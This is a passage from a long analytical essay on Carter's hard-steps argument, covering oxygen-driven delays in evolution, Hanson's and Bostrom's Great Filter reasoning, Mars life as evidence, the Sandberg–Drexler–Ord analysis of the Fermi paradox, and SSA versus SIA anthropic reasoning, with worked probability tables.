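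They discuss oxygen more than any other condition. The air contained almost none until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. For a long time afterwards, most estimates put oxygen at no less than 1 to 10 per cent of its present level, though a few go below 1 per cent. It settled near the modern level only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed.

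| Step | What it needed | When the Earth first provided it (billion years ago) | Early evidence of the step (billion years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | Oceans, and an end to sterilising impacts | 4.5 to 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | Perhaps seas below about 70 °C | Disputed | 2.4 |
| Eukaryotes | 0.001 to 0.4% of present oxygen | 2.4 to 2.2 | 1.7 to 1.6 |
| Many-celled animals | Perhaps 0.1 to 1% of present oxygen | Disputed | 0.6 |
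| *Homo sapiens* | 53 to 59% of present oxygen | 0.4 | 0.0003 |

Life began without oxygen and probably could not have begun with it. By these dates, life took between 200 and 800 million years to appear after the Earth became habitable.

Photosynthesis is the least convincing case. Modern cyanobacteria, the group that evolved it, cannot grow above 70 to 73 °C. Some chemical evidence from ancient rocks suggests that the seas were hotter than that more than 2.5 billion years ago, so cyanobacteria may have been unable to evolve until the seas cooled. But many climate models give temperatures of 0 to 40 °C for the same period. If those models are right, something else must have caused the delay, perhaps a shortage of land and fresh water.

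The Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 billion years ago, provided the little oxygen that eukaryotes needed. The oldest fossils that look like eukaryotes are at least half a billion years younger. If those fossils belong to extinct side branches, the ancestor of all living eukaryotes may have appeared hundreds of millions of years later still. Lack of oxygen explains why eukaryotes did not appear before the event, but not why they took so long afterwards.

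Nobody knows the minimum oxygen level for animals. By some estimates the air had enough oxygen hundreds of millions of years before animals appeared, and by others only at about the time they did. In one laboratory experiment, clusters of yeast cells grew larger with no oxygen, or with 72 per cent of the present level, than with 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have kept early bodies small. Yeast may be a poor guide, though, because the ancestors of animals probably had beating hairs that could drive oxygen-rich water through a colony.

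The human case is the clearest. The figure of 53 to 59 per cent comes from the highest places where people live permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. Both levels became reliably available about 400 million years ago.

Mills and colleagues add that nutrients, ozone, salt, ice ages and plate tectonics may also have mattered. That is plausible, but with so many possible conditions and so few measured thresholds, one could find a delay to explain almost any arrival date.

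### What a delay does to Carter's inference

To see how much a delay matters, suppose a single trial-and-error step leads to observers, and the habitable window is 5.5 billion years, of which 4.5 billion have passed. In the first case below, the step could have happened at any time. In the second, it had to wait 4.1 billion years for oxygen, so only 0.4 billion years of a 1.4-billion-year window have passed. The figures are probability densities for our actual date, given success, and should be compared within each column.

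| Expected time τ (billion years) | No delay | Delay of 4.1 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Without a delay, an expected time of a hundred million years can't plausibly be reconciled with our date. With the delay, it fits the date only four times worse than a trillion years does, and half a billion years fits slightly better than a trillion. This removes Carter's case against fast evolution. The date doesn't support another conclusion in its place, because it is compatible with almost any expected time of a hundred million years or more.

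However, this calculation assumes the delay, which itself needs explaining. Oxygen took about 4.1 billion years to reach modern levels on a planet that stays habitable for about 5.5 billion. Carter was puzzled that evolution took about as long as the Sun's lifetime, and we can be equally puzzled that the rise of oxygen did too.

If oxygen usually rises much faster on other planets than it did on Earth, most observers should find themselves on younger planets, and we are unusual. Daniel Mills seems open to this. He told Nautilus, in *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), that intelligent life might need much less time where suitable conditions come sooner. If oxygen usually rises much more slowly, most planets stop being habitable before civilisations can arise, and civilisations are rare for geological reasons. Observers would be both common and usually late only if the typical delay is close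 to ours. Carter set this coincidence aside in advance, but it now has a possible mechanism. Mills and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the Earth was fast, typical or slow.

They give reasons for thinking that oxygen was bound to rise once photosynthesis had evolved. On one view, oxygen took only about 100,000 years to overwhelm the gases that had been removing it. On another, the rise was delayed for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps until the Earth's interior cooled and volcanic activity changed. Either way, oxygen would have risen given enough time. They accept that if the rise was improbable, a version of Carter's model would survive, with geological hard steps instead of biological ones. They also accept that a planet's mass, composition and distance from its star may be one-chance steps, since on some planets the rocks and gases might absorb oxygen forever.

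### Why an easy step might look unique

One reason to think the five steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler used uniqueness as a test of difficulty in their 1986 book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, so evolving them can hardly be difficult, whereas every living eukaryote descends from a single ancestor. Mills and colleagues describe three ways a likely step could still look unique.

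The evidence of other origins may have vanished. In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations tend to be much older than repeated ones, as we should expect if traces of the lineages that died out are lost over time. He also looked at groups that had independently evolved a repeated innovation fairly recently, such as a shell tooth that some marine snails use in hunting. Between 50 and 75 per cent of those with a fossil record contained five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out.

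The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* shows how an evolutionary step could happen more than once yet appear unique. Plants and algae photosynthesise in small compartments called plastids, which descend from cyanobacteria that an early eukaryote took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but *Paulinella* took in a different cyanobacterium only 90 to 140 million years ago. The amoeba's own genes now supply that cyanobacterium with proteins, which is a hallmark of a true cell compartment, so some biologists count it as a second origin of plastids, still at an early stage. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three species had lived and died out a billion years ago, any fossils they left would almost certainly not have revealed a separate origin.

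*Paulinella* is good evidence that plastids were not a hard step, since they are known to have originated twice in little more than a billion years. It is less useful for assessing the five candidates. The amoeba acquired photosynthesis by swallowing something that already had it, so we can learn little from it about how hard it was for bacteria to evolve photosynthesis.

A second possibility is that established life keeps newcomers out. Bacteria evolved ways of living on light at least twice, once with chlorophyll and once with a pigment called retinal. One system uses light more efficiently and the other uses protein more efficiently, so together they may leave no room for a third. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* concludes that a trait can evolve rarely without being hard to evolve, and suggests that the same could be true of the origin of life and of eukaryotes.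 But established life does not always keep newcomers out, since *Paulinella* acquired its own plastids long after algae had filled the seas.

Life can also destroy the conditions in which it began. The first cells needed chemistry that works only without oxygen, and their descendants added oxygen to the air. After that, life could not have started again anywhere exposed to the air, even if it had started easily the first time.

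Mills and colleagues apply these ideas to the five steps. They cite an estimate that life could have begun ten or more times, with only one line surviving. Some puzzling early fossils might be of organisms that resembled eukaryotes but arose from separate mergers of simple cells. At least four groups besides animals evolved complex bodies, although none has cells that swallow food as animal cells do. Our species may have driven its closest competitors, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction.

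This weakens the argument from uniqueness but does not show that the steps were easy. If the first success always prevents a second, we will find exactly one origin whether the step was easy or hard. Competition also cannot explain a long wait for the *first* success. For 400 million years before humans, there was enough oxygen for a technological species and no existing one to prevent it from evolving. Carter himself inferred improbability from the date of our arrival, and later authors used uniqueness mainly to identify the steps.

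*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) may offer better reasons for expecting two steps to be hard: the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to read it, but in a cell the code also contains the instructions for building that machinery, so each seems to need the other first. These steps are close to the two Carter suggested in 1983, and neither is on the list of five in this form. The argument addresses how difficult the steps are, which dates cannot show, but it does not estimate how long they take. The paper presents its account of the Great Filter as a conjecture, and co-author Paul Davies, a physicist, told Nautilus that the case about hard steps was "far from proven either way".

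### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* and added a response to their published version on 21 February 2025. He grants that any one transition might have been waiting for oxygen or something else, because we know too little to rule it out. But he thinks a model without hard steps doesn't explain why the big transitions are spread fairly evenly through the Earth's history, why the gaps between them are about as long as the time the Earth has left, or why the sky is empty. Carter's model accounts for the first two, since the gaps and the remaining time should all have the same average length. Without hard steps, Hanson says, the match with the remaining time looks like a "remarkable coincidence".

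The even spacing is weaker evidence than it seems. The four gaps between the five candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Four random gaps would all be within a factor of three of each other only about 10 per cent of the time, and within a factor of two only 3 per cent, so the dates are, if anything, a little too even for Carter's model. Part of the reason may be that people choose the candidates with spacing in mind, in which case even spacing proves little. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, says that candidates should be well spaced, and argues that a cluster of very early transitions cannot contain more than one hard step.

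The match with the remaining time favours Hanson only slightly. Suppose that, without hard steps, the Earth's remaining time was equally likely to be anything up to 5 billion years. The chance of it being within a factor of two of the average gap would then be 25 per cent. With five hard steps, the chance is about 43 per cent. On these assumptions, the match favours Hanson by less than two to one.

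Hanson's point about the sky is more serious. He estimates that visibly expanding civilisations arise about once per million galaxies. Mills and colleagues predict that, without hard biological or geological steps, technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson concludes that an enormous one-chance step would then have to lie ahead of us, or that visible expansion might be impossible, and complains that Mills and colleagues never discuss this.

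They could reply that planets with the right starting conditions are extremely rare, which would put much of the filter at the very beginning. But then their model would no longer make civilisations common. The empty sky does not refute their account of the Earth's past, but anyone who accepts that account has to place the filter elsewhere.

### Delays with hard steps

Watson tries to combine hard steps with slow planetary change. He proposes that a hard step such as photosynthesis sets off a slow change in the whole planet, and that the next step cannot happen until that change is complete. As in Hanson and colleagues' treatment of delays, this leaves less time for the hard steps, so fewer of them are consistent with when we appeared.

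Watson estimates that oxygen took about 0.5 billion years to build up after photosynthesis evolved, and that eukaryotes took at least another billion to transform the planet. If the habitable period T is 5.7 billion years and humans arrived 80 per cent of the way through, four hard steps fit best without these delays, and between two and three fit best with delays of 1.5 billion years. Watson prefers three steps, the origins of photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans, though he notes that eukaryotes appeared fairly soon after the Great Oxidation Event and may not have been so unlikely.

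Both sides therefore agree that the Earth changed slowly and that evolution had to wait for those changes, but they disagree about what started them. Watson thinks it was a lucky biological event that never happens on most planets, while Mills and colleagues think it was something that life would probably have done anyway.

Telescopes could help to settle this, because the atmospheres of Earth-like planets should differ:

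| If this is true | What telescopes should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is hard | Signs of life are rare |
| Life is easy, but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard | Atmospheres like the early Earth's may be common, but oxygen-rich ones are rare |
| There are no hard steps | Oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older planets, and so are signs of technology |

Watson expects the second result and says that finding oxygen might falsify the hard-steps model. However, starlight can also produce oxygen on a lifeless planet. Finding oxygen and methane together would be stronger evidence of life, because the two gases destroy each other and something has to keep replacing them.

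Even so, finding many oxygen-rich planets would rule out only the hard steps up to that point. Those planets could have no life more intelligent than algae, and the evolution of intelligence could still be extremely improbable. Signs of technology would test that more directly. Mills and colleagues also propose checking whether the five steps really happened only once, and measuring what each step needed to compare with reconstructions of the ancient Earth. They write that they "do not claim to have successfully falsified" Carter's model, only to have put forward a testable alternative.

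### A link between starlight and oxygen

If evolution has to wait for oxygen, and oxygen depends on the star, then Carter was wrong to treat the two timescales as unrelated. The astrophysicist Mario Livio worked out an example in 1999. According to Livio, in *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?*, life on land needs an ozone layer to block ultraviolet light, and ozone forms from oxygen. In his model, the first oxygen comes from ultraviolet light splitting water vapour, so it builds up faster around hotter stars, which give off more of this light. Hotter stars also burn out sooner. Putting these together, he got:

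evolution time / star's lifetime ≈ 0.4 × (star's lifetime / Sun's lifetime)¹·⁷

This gives an evolution time of about 0.6 billion years for a star that lasts 5 billion years, 4 billion for the Sun, and about 12 billion for a star that lasts 15 billion. A star that lasts longer than roughly 17 billion years dies before its evolution time has passed. Livio argued that longer-lived stars are more numerous, so most civilisations should arise where evolution takes up a large part of the star's life. We should then expect our late arrival, even if civilisations are common.

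Livio assumed that the number of stars increases in proportion to their lifetime, but the distribution of stellar masses he cites, converted into lifetimes, gives slightly fewer stars for each extra billion years. *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007) puts the shortest lifetime his model allows at about 3 billion years. With that limit, his assumption implies that 68 per cent of suitable stars would get observers after at least 40 per cent of the star's life. Correcting this lowers the figure to 42 per cent, so arriving as late as we did would still be quite ordinary.

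A bigger problem is the 0.4, which is the Earth's 4 billion years divided by the Sun's 10 billion. The formula describes how the evolution time might vary from star to star, but it is based on the near-match in our own case, so it can't explain that match. Two timescales can be linked without being equal. If evolution always took a hundred times as long as the star lasted, the two would be perfectly linked and there would be no observers.

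The chemistry is also doubtful because, according to Mills and colleagues, photosynthesis is the only considerable source of oxygen. *Cosmology and the Origin of Life*, which repeats the model, acknowledges "obvious weak links". Livio called the model a simple example of how a link could arise, and conceded that Carter's argument would apply again if evolution times varied widely around the formula's values. In *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018), he wrote that the model showed only that Carter *could* be wrong.

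If a link of this kind exists and the typical ratio is near one, Carter's reason for setting aside the possibility that τ is about equal to T no longer holds. We cannot tell that possibility from a much longer τ using our arrival date, so his conclusion would have little support.

### Catastrophes that reset the clock

Ćirković and colleagues, building on a 1999 proposal by the astronomer James Annis, suggest that gamma-ray bursts delayed our arrival. These enormous explosions of dying or colliding stars could damage life across much of the Galaxy. The team cites an estimate that a burst could kill eukaryotes up to about 46,000 light years away. In their account, bursts were once so frequent that they kept setting evolution back everywhere. As bursts became rarer, many planets got a long enough break at about the same time. The Earth would then be "rare in time, not in space", with many other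 planets now at a similar stage.

One test of the idea used a simulated galaxy of a million habitable planets, all 12 billion years old. Each planet got a random time for intelligence to evolve, between 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ years, with each factor of ten equally likely. Bursts became less frequent over time, and each one had a probability Q of resetting any given planet to the beginning. The number of planets with intelligent life grew smoothly when Q was small, but when Q was large it grew in sudden steps separated by pauses of about a billion years, so the planets' histories were no longer independent.

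This shows that catastrophes could synchronise evolution, but not that evolution would be quick without them. About three quarters of the simulated planets had evolution times longer than the age of the galaxy, and would usually have failed even without bursts. The bursts also decline slowly in the simulation. Their frequency falls by a factor of e every 5 billion years, so today's rate would still be about 41 per cent of the rate when the Earth formed. That decline could matter a great deal if evolution needs a long break between bursts. If bursts fell from five per billion years to two, the chance of a quiet billion years would rise from 0.7 to 13 per cent. The chance of a quiet hundred million years would rise from 61 to 82 per cent.

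The main difficulty with resets by gamma-ray bursts is that eukaryotes have survived on Earth for at least 1.6 billion years, so no burst has reset the planet to simple cells in that time. If intelligence usually took a hundred million years to evolve after a reset, we should have appeared more than a billion years ago. Smaller setbacks are possible. Under one hypothesis, a gamma-ray burst caused a mass extinction 440 million years ago, but animals survived it. Resets could explain part of our lateness only if combined with a slower change, such as the rise of oxygen.

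Ćirković and colleagues also dispute the assumption, which they find in Barrow and Tipler, that intelligence becomes steadily more probable with time. They argue that the fossil record shows no clear trend towards intelligence, any more than towards a particular shape of spiral shell. But Carter's model does not require such a trend. If a step has the same chance of happening each year, the chance that it has *already happened* still rises with time, as they accept. Their stronger point is that the basic model leaves out catastrophes, which can undo progress.

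They limit their claim to the Milky Way. They allow that a steady rise might reappear across a large enough collection of galaxies, but consider this irrelevant to practical searches. It is relevant to the Great Filter, because the filter's size is inferred from the absence of visible expansion across a great many galaxies. A burst in one galaxy does not reset life in another, so catastrophes could explain that absence only if they had held life back until recently in nearly all of them.

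## Does an improbable past step mean that the filter is behind us?

Even if Carter was right that our evolution included at least one hard step, it doesn't follow that humanity has already passed the Great Filter. The step may not have been nearly improbable enough to explain why we see no other civilizations, and even an extremely improbable past step would not rule out another major barrier ahead.

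The empty sky limits only the product of the two parts of the filter, p(past) × p(future), to about 10⁻²². Carter's argument puts an upper bound on p(past) but no lower bound. A single hard step that takes ten habitable windows on average succeeds on about one suitable planet in ten, which leaves a factor of about 10⁻²¹ to be found elsewhere in the filter. A much harder step could account for the whole filter, and we can't tell from our arrival date how hard the step was.

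### Five hard steps

Adding more hard steps doesn't remove the difficulty. For five in a row, the chance of finishing within the window T is about T⁵/(5! × τ₁ × … × τ₅), which comes to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ when every expected time is 10T. Dividing 10⁻²² by that number leaves a factor of about 10⁻¹⁵ for everything else. Longer expected times leave less:

| Expected time of each step | Chance of completing all five | Factor left to explain |
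|---|---|---|
| 10T | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100T | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1,000T | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 9,600T | 10⁻²² | none |

The average dates of the steps are practically the same in every row, so we can't use the fossil record to work out which row applies to us.

The filter remaining in the last column need not all be in our future. The limit of 10⁻²² is per star, and many stars may have no suitable planet. If only one in a thousand has one, the first row leaves 10⁻¹² and the third leaves 10⁻². Life may also have had only one chance to get something right at the beginning, such as its genetic code. The total size of the filter is also uncertain. Five steps at 1,000T would cover all or nearly all of the smaller filter implied by the 2021 model of loud civilisations.

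The last row doesn't guarantee survival either, because p(future) could still be one in a million for reasons unrelated to the empty sky. Bostrom (2008) likewise points out in *Where Are They?* that intelligent life could be extremely unlikely to arise and also very unlikely to go on to colonise space.

### Hanson's eleven steps

In his 1998 essay, Hanson sketched a division that puts most of the filter in the past. He took about nine hard steps in evolution and added two steps that allow only one chance: getting the right sort of planet at the start and surviving at the end. If each of the eleven steps lets through one candidate in a hundred, together they let through one in 10²². We would then have passed ten of the steps and have a 1 per cent chance of passing the last. The steps could also differ in difficulty and still give the same total.

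Hanson translated a factor of 100 into an expected time of about 30 billion years for each trial-and-error step. He seems to have compared this with 0.3 billion years, the typical interval he found in the fossil record. But the steps share one window, so a slow step can use time left over from a quick one. By Hanson's own dates the window is about 4.8 billion years, and the formula then gives nine such steps a joint chance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. To get the 10⁻¹⁸ he needed, each step's expected time would have to be about 115 billion years. This doesn't weaken his proposal much, since we have no reason to find 115 billion years less plausible than 30 billion.

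The factor of 100 is harder to justify. If one candidate in ten passed each evolutionary step, the past filter, including the planet, would be only 10⁻¹¹, and the future filter would have to account for the other 10⁻¹¹. The fossil record could look much the same in either case. Hanson offered his division as a possibility and called the size of the last step "the ominous question". He thought most of the filter was probably in the evolution of life and intelligence, because we understand those steps least. But he also warned against attributing miracles to whatever we don't understand, and that warning seems to apply to his own preference.

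In a later post, *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, Hanson argues that a filter divided evenly among steps is worse for us than one divided unevenly. He imagines fifteen candidate steps, ten in the past and five in the future, and a total filter of sixty factors of two, or about one in 10¹⁸. If every step contributes equally, the future steps account for twenty factors of two, and our chance of getting through them is about one in a million. If a single step chosen at random accounts for the whole filter, there is a two-thirds chance that it is behind us and we face no further filter.

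He thought the geological evidence was encouraging. A study had estimated that the Earth would stay habitable for another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, which suggests only one or two hard steps, so the trial-and-error part of the filter may be quite lumpy. But as he acknowledged, this is not evidence about how lumpy the one-chance steps are. The two-thirds figure also comes from counting the candidates on a list and treating them as equally likely, so splitting one past step into three would make the answer more optimistic without any new evidence.

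### What could lie ahead?

We can't detect either of the one-chance steps among Hanson's eleven from the dates. The rarity of suitable planets doesn't affect the timetable on those that exist, and survival has left no trace because it hasn't happened yet. Two galaxies could each have a thousand civilisations at our stage. If those in one all go on to settle the stars and those in the other all die out within a century, the fossils on their home planets could still be identical today.

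In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that the future filter is probably not another slow trial-and-error step. He expects that if we ever expand visibly, we will do it in far less than a million years, whereas the great transitions of the past were hundreds of millions of years apart. Another hard step would take too long, so he concludes that only short delays and one-chance steps remain. The step would also have to be extremely hard. For a search to have only a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success in the billion years the Earth may have left, it would have to take 10²⁴ years on average. That is possible if expansion needs something close to unachievable, but it is a strange thing to expect of a civilisation that can search deliberately. Hanson's argument rests, however, on a forecast about technology that Carter's model can't confirm.

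A reader of that post suggested that Hanson had left out "don't fail" steps, in which a civilisation must avoid some unlikely disaster every year. If the risk is r per year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−rt), so a yearly risk of one in 29,000 reduces the chance of lasting a million years to 10⁻¹⁵. But a civilisation that needed only a thousand years to start expanding would survive the same risk 97 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that every civilisation faces the same risk forever. If just one civilisation in a million found a way to make itself safe and then expanded, p(future) would be at least one in a million, whatever happened to the others.

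For this reason, Bostrom sets a high standard for a future filter. It must destroy or permanently hold back almost every civilisation that gets this far, so a good chance of destroying humanity isn't enough. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A society that collapses for a few thousand years makes no difference either, since other planets may have had a head start of billions of years. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is some technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and hardly any survive.

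Nuclear weapons are an obvious suggestion, and *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Cowing, 2026) reports on an analysis that treats self-destruction after industrialisation as a partial explanation of the Fermi paradox. "Partial" is about right, because even very high odds of self-destruction would explain only some of the filter. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids devastating war or ecological disaster, and that would account for only six of the filter's 22 factors of ten.

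### Why life on Mars could be bad news

The dates don't show how improbable the past steps were, so we need other evidence. Bostrom suggests looking for life on Mars, and he hopes we find none. "Dead rocks and lifeless sands would lift my spirit," he writes. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has presumably begun on millions of others in the Galaxy. The origin of life could then make up little of the filter, and more of the filter would have to come later.

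The more complex the life, the worse the news would be. Microbes would rule out only the steps up to simple cells, and we could still hope that the filter lay later in our past. Something like a trilobite would rule out many more steps, and a vertebrate skeleton would leave hardly any past candidates except intelligence. Hanson's fifteen candidates, ten of them in our past, allow rough estimates. If the filter is one random step, the chance that it is behind us falls from 67 to 58 per cent if microbes rule out three past steps, and to 17 per cent if a fossil vertebrate rules out nine. If the filter is instead spread evenly over the remaining candidates, our chance of getting through falls from one in a million to one in 34 million with microbes, and to about one in 10¹⁵ with the vertebrate.

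For any of this to follow, Martian life must have begun separately from ours. Rocks travel between the two planets, so microbes may have too, in which case we would still know of only one origin. Hanson adds that the two planets must not have shared an unusual environment that made it easy for life to begin here but hardly anywhere else. He also considers the possibility that life began before the Solar System existed and spread to both planets. The early steps could then have had about ten billion years to happen. But if life spread widely, the next step could have happened in many more places, so the later steps would have to be even harder if they are to explain the empty sky.

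Life on Earth is poor evidence of how likely life is to begin, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life. Life on Mars that arose independently would avoid this selection effect, because we could have existed without it.

Scientists already have some reason to look closely at Martian rocks. In *Mars could hold the secrets to the origins of life*, Hoel describes a paper in *Nature* about "leopard spots" on one rock, which contain minerals like those left on Earth by microbes that live on iron and sulphur. In *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock*, Inyama (2026) reports that either life or ordinary chemistry could have made the organic molecules on another rock, and that only samples brought back to Earth can settle which did. NASA has begun a new effort to fetch the samples that its Perseverance rover has collected (Anderson 2026, *Mars Sample Return*).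 Even if microbes did make the spots, we would still need to know whether those microbes were related to us, and we probably can't learn that from the spots.

Verendel and Häggström (2016), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, examined whether Bayesian reasoning supports Hanson and Bostrom on this point and found that the answer depends critically on the prior. A simplified calculation shows why. It gives p(past) and p(future) separate log-uniform priors, then discards every combination whose product is above 10⁻²². The last two columns show the probability that civilisations at our stage have a better than 1 per cent chance of expanding.

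| Range allowed for p(past) | Range allowed for p(future) | Before the empty sky | After the empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 to 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 24% |
| 1 to 10⁻³⁰ | 1 to 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 19% |
| 1 to 10⁻²⁰ | 1 to 10⁻⁸ | 25% | 0% |
| 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1 to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2% | 1.6% |

Finding life that arose independently on Mars would narrow the range for p(past) by ruling out an astronomically improbable origin of life. If that took us from the first row to the second, we would have slightly less reason for hope. If it took us to the third, past steps alone could no longer explain the empty sky, and we would lose that hope entirely. Bostrom is therefore right that the discovery would be bad news, but how bad depends on how improbable we thought the later steps might be. In the last row, the pessimism comes from the prior, because our prospects look poor even before we consider the empty sky.

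### Is the empty sky surprising?

The first row of that table resembles the view of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argue that the empty sky seems to need a special explanation only because people put single best guesses into the Drake equation, as if they were certain of every factor.

The introductory example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the average value of 0.1 for all nine, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about a hundred civilisations, and an empty one would be practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, about 21 per cent of galaxies are empty, because a few of the factors may happen to be small enough to make the product tiny.

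In the real equation, the origin of life is by far the largest uncertainty. Nobody knows how much of a young planet has suitable chemistry, or how large a molecule has to assemble by chance before natural selection can take over. The odds against a random assembly grow exponentially with its size, so a modest uncertainty about the size becomes an enormous uncertainty about the odds. Sandberg and colleagues represented this uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of fifty orders of magnitude. They centred it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a generous choice that makes their conclusion harder to reach.

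Before the silence was taken into account, the average number of civilisations in the Galaxy came out at 27 million, but the median was 0.32. There was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Adding the fact that nobody has settled our part of the Galaxy raised the two probabilities to 99.6 and 85 per cent.

This greatly weakens the case for a future filter. Suppose you give a 10 per cent probability to some barrier that stops every civilisation from expanding. With the best guesses in the introductory example, an empty sky is practically impossible without the barrier, so seeing one should make you almost certain that the barrier exists. But if the chance of an empty sky without the barrier is at least 38 per cent, an empty sky is at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely with the barrier as without it,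 and your 10 per cent rises to no more than 23 per cent.

Sandberg and colleagues also checked which factors we should revise because of the silence. When they included the absence of settlement, the median share of planets with life fell from 0.64 to about 3 × 10⁻³⁸, while the median lifetime of a civilisation stayed at about a million years. They concluded that the improbable step is probably in the past, and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

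That result depends heavily on which factors they allowed to vary widely. They assumed that between 1 and 100 per cent of civilisations become detectable, so the model left little room for a large future filter. If interstellar expansion is impossible, the share that expand is zero, which is well outside that range. They accept that their conclusion could change if this factor proves radically uncertain, or if the uncertainty about the past shrinks to less than seven factors of ten. They also assumed that the factors are independent, but allowing for events that affect many planets at once, such as gamma-ray bursts, made only a modest difference.

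It still seems right to treat past and future filters differently. We know of chemical processes whose odds could easily be one in 10⁵⁰, while a future filter that strong would have to stop virtually every civilisation.

But a discovery on Mars could weaken their optimism more than it may seem. In their main model, nearly all of the uncertainty about the past is in the origin of life, and the probability that intelligence later evolves varies by only a factor of a thousand. Finding that life began independently on Mars could therefore remove most of the uncertainty they rely on. Some might remain, because they count life only if its genetic system is good enough for complex organisms to evolve, and Martian microbes might have had a simpler one. The discovery would also be less worrying than their main model suggests to anyone who thinks that eukaryotes or intelligence could be extremely improbable.

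In *Where is everybody?*, Claude (2026), Anthropic's AI model, reaches a similar but less confident conclusion. It gives a 73 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy with nobody on the way from another galaxy, and a 16 per cent chance that civilisations have arisen but never spread, most likely because of a barrier that would stop us too. When Claude varied the assumptions at random, the typical chance that we are alone fell to 56 per cent, and the assumptions behind other well-known views gave chances from 13 to 94 per cent. The result depended most on what we should infer from our own existence. Sandberg and colleagues infer nothing from it in their model, whereas SIA would shift the odds back towards a future filter.

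## Which assumption about sampling observers does the argument need?

Carter's argument assumes that we should regard humanity as a random draw from all "comparable intelligent observers", as his 2008 paper calls them, wherever and whenever they live. This is why we divide by the chance of success when we calculate how likely our arrival date is. Some philosophers and statisticians reject the assumption. Without the division, we would infer from the same date a step that takes, on average, only about as long as our own evolution did.

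### Jackets and chimpanzees

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which Bostrom named, you reason as if you were randomly drawn from a set of actual observers, called your reference class. SSA doesn't specify which observers belong to that class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you instead favour hypotheses on which more observers are in your situation.

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, compares the two rules using imaginary coin tosses. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people, each alone in a white room. If the coin lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones. If it lands tails, all ten get red. You wake up and see that your jacket is red. Let n be the number of people with your evidence and r the number in the reference class. Then, with ∝ meaning "is proportional to":

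SSA: new probability ∝ prior × n/r

SIA: new probability ∝ prior × n

If all ten people are in the reference class, n/r is 1/10 for heads and 1 for tails, while n is 1 for heads and 10 for tails. Either quantity gives odds of ten to one in favour of tails, so the probability of heads is 1/11.

The rules give different probabilities when the coin also determines how many people there are. Suppose heads creates one person and tails creates a million, all in identical rooms. Under SSA the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because everybody has your evidence in both cases. Under SIA it falls to about one in a million.

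Now suppose heads creates one human and nine chimpanzees, and tails creates ten humans. You find that you are human. Under SIA the probability of heads is 1/11 again. Under SSA it is also 1/11 if the reference class includes chimpanzees, because you would then have only a 1/10 chance of being human if the coin landed heads. If the class includes only humans, the probability is 1/2.

### Two readings of the same date

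We can apply both rules to Carter's problem. Suppose there are a great many suitable planets, N, each with a habitable window T, and a single trial-and-error step with an expected time τ leads to observers. The number of planets where observers arise around date t is proportional to N(1/τ)e^(−t/τ). The number where they arise at any date is N(1 − e^(−T/τ)). If every inhabited planet has about as many observers as any other, these two numbers can stand for n and r:

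likelihood under SSA = (1/τ)e^(−t/τ) / (1 − e^(−T/τ))

likelihood under SIA ∝ (1/τ)e^(−t/τ)

The SSA formula, which Carter's conclusion relies on, levels off when τ is long. The SIA likelihood is highest when τ equals t, which for us is 4.5 billion years, and keeps falling as τ grows beyond that. Once τ is much longer than t, each tenfold increase in τ makes observers at our date ten times rarer, and under SIA that is evidence against the larger τ.

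A log-uniform prior on τ that extends far in both directions has a density proportional to 1/τ. Multiplying this by the SIA likelihood gives (1/τ²)e^(−t/τ). If we write x for t/τ, the density for x is simply e⁻ˣ. For τ to be more than k times as long as t, x must be below 1/k, and the chance of that is:

P(τ > kt) = 1 − e^(−1/k)

So there is a 9.5 per cent chance that the expected time is more than ten times as long as our evolution took, and a 1 per cent chance that it is more than a hundred times as long.

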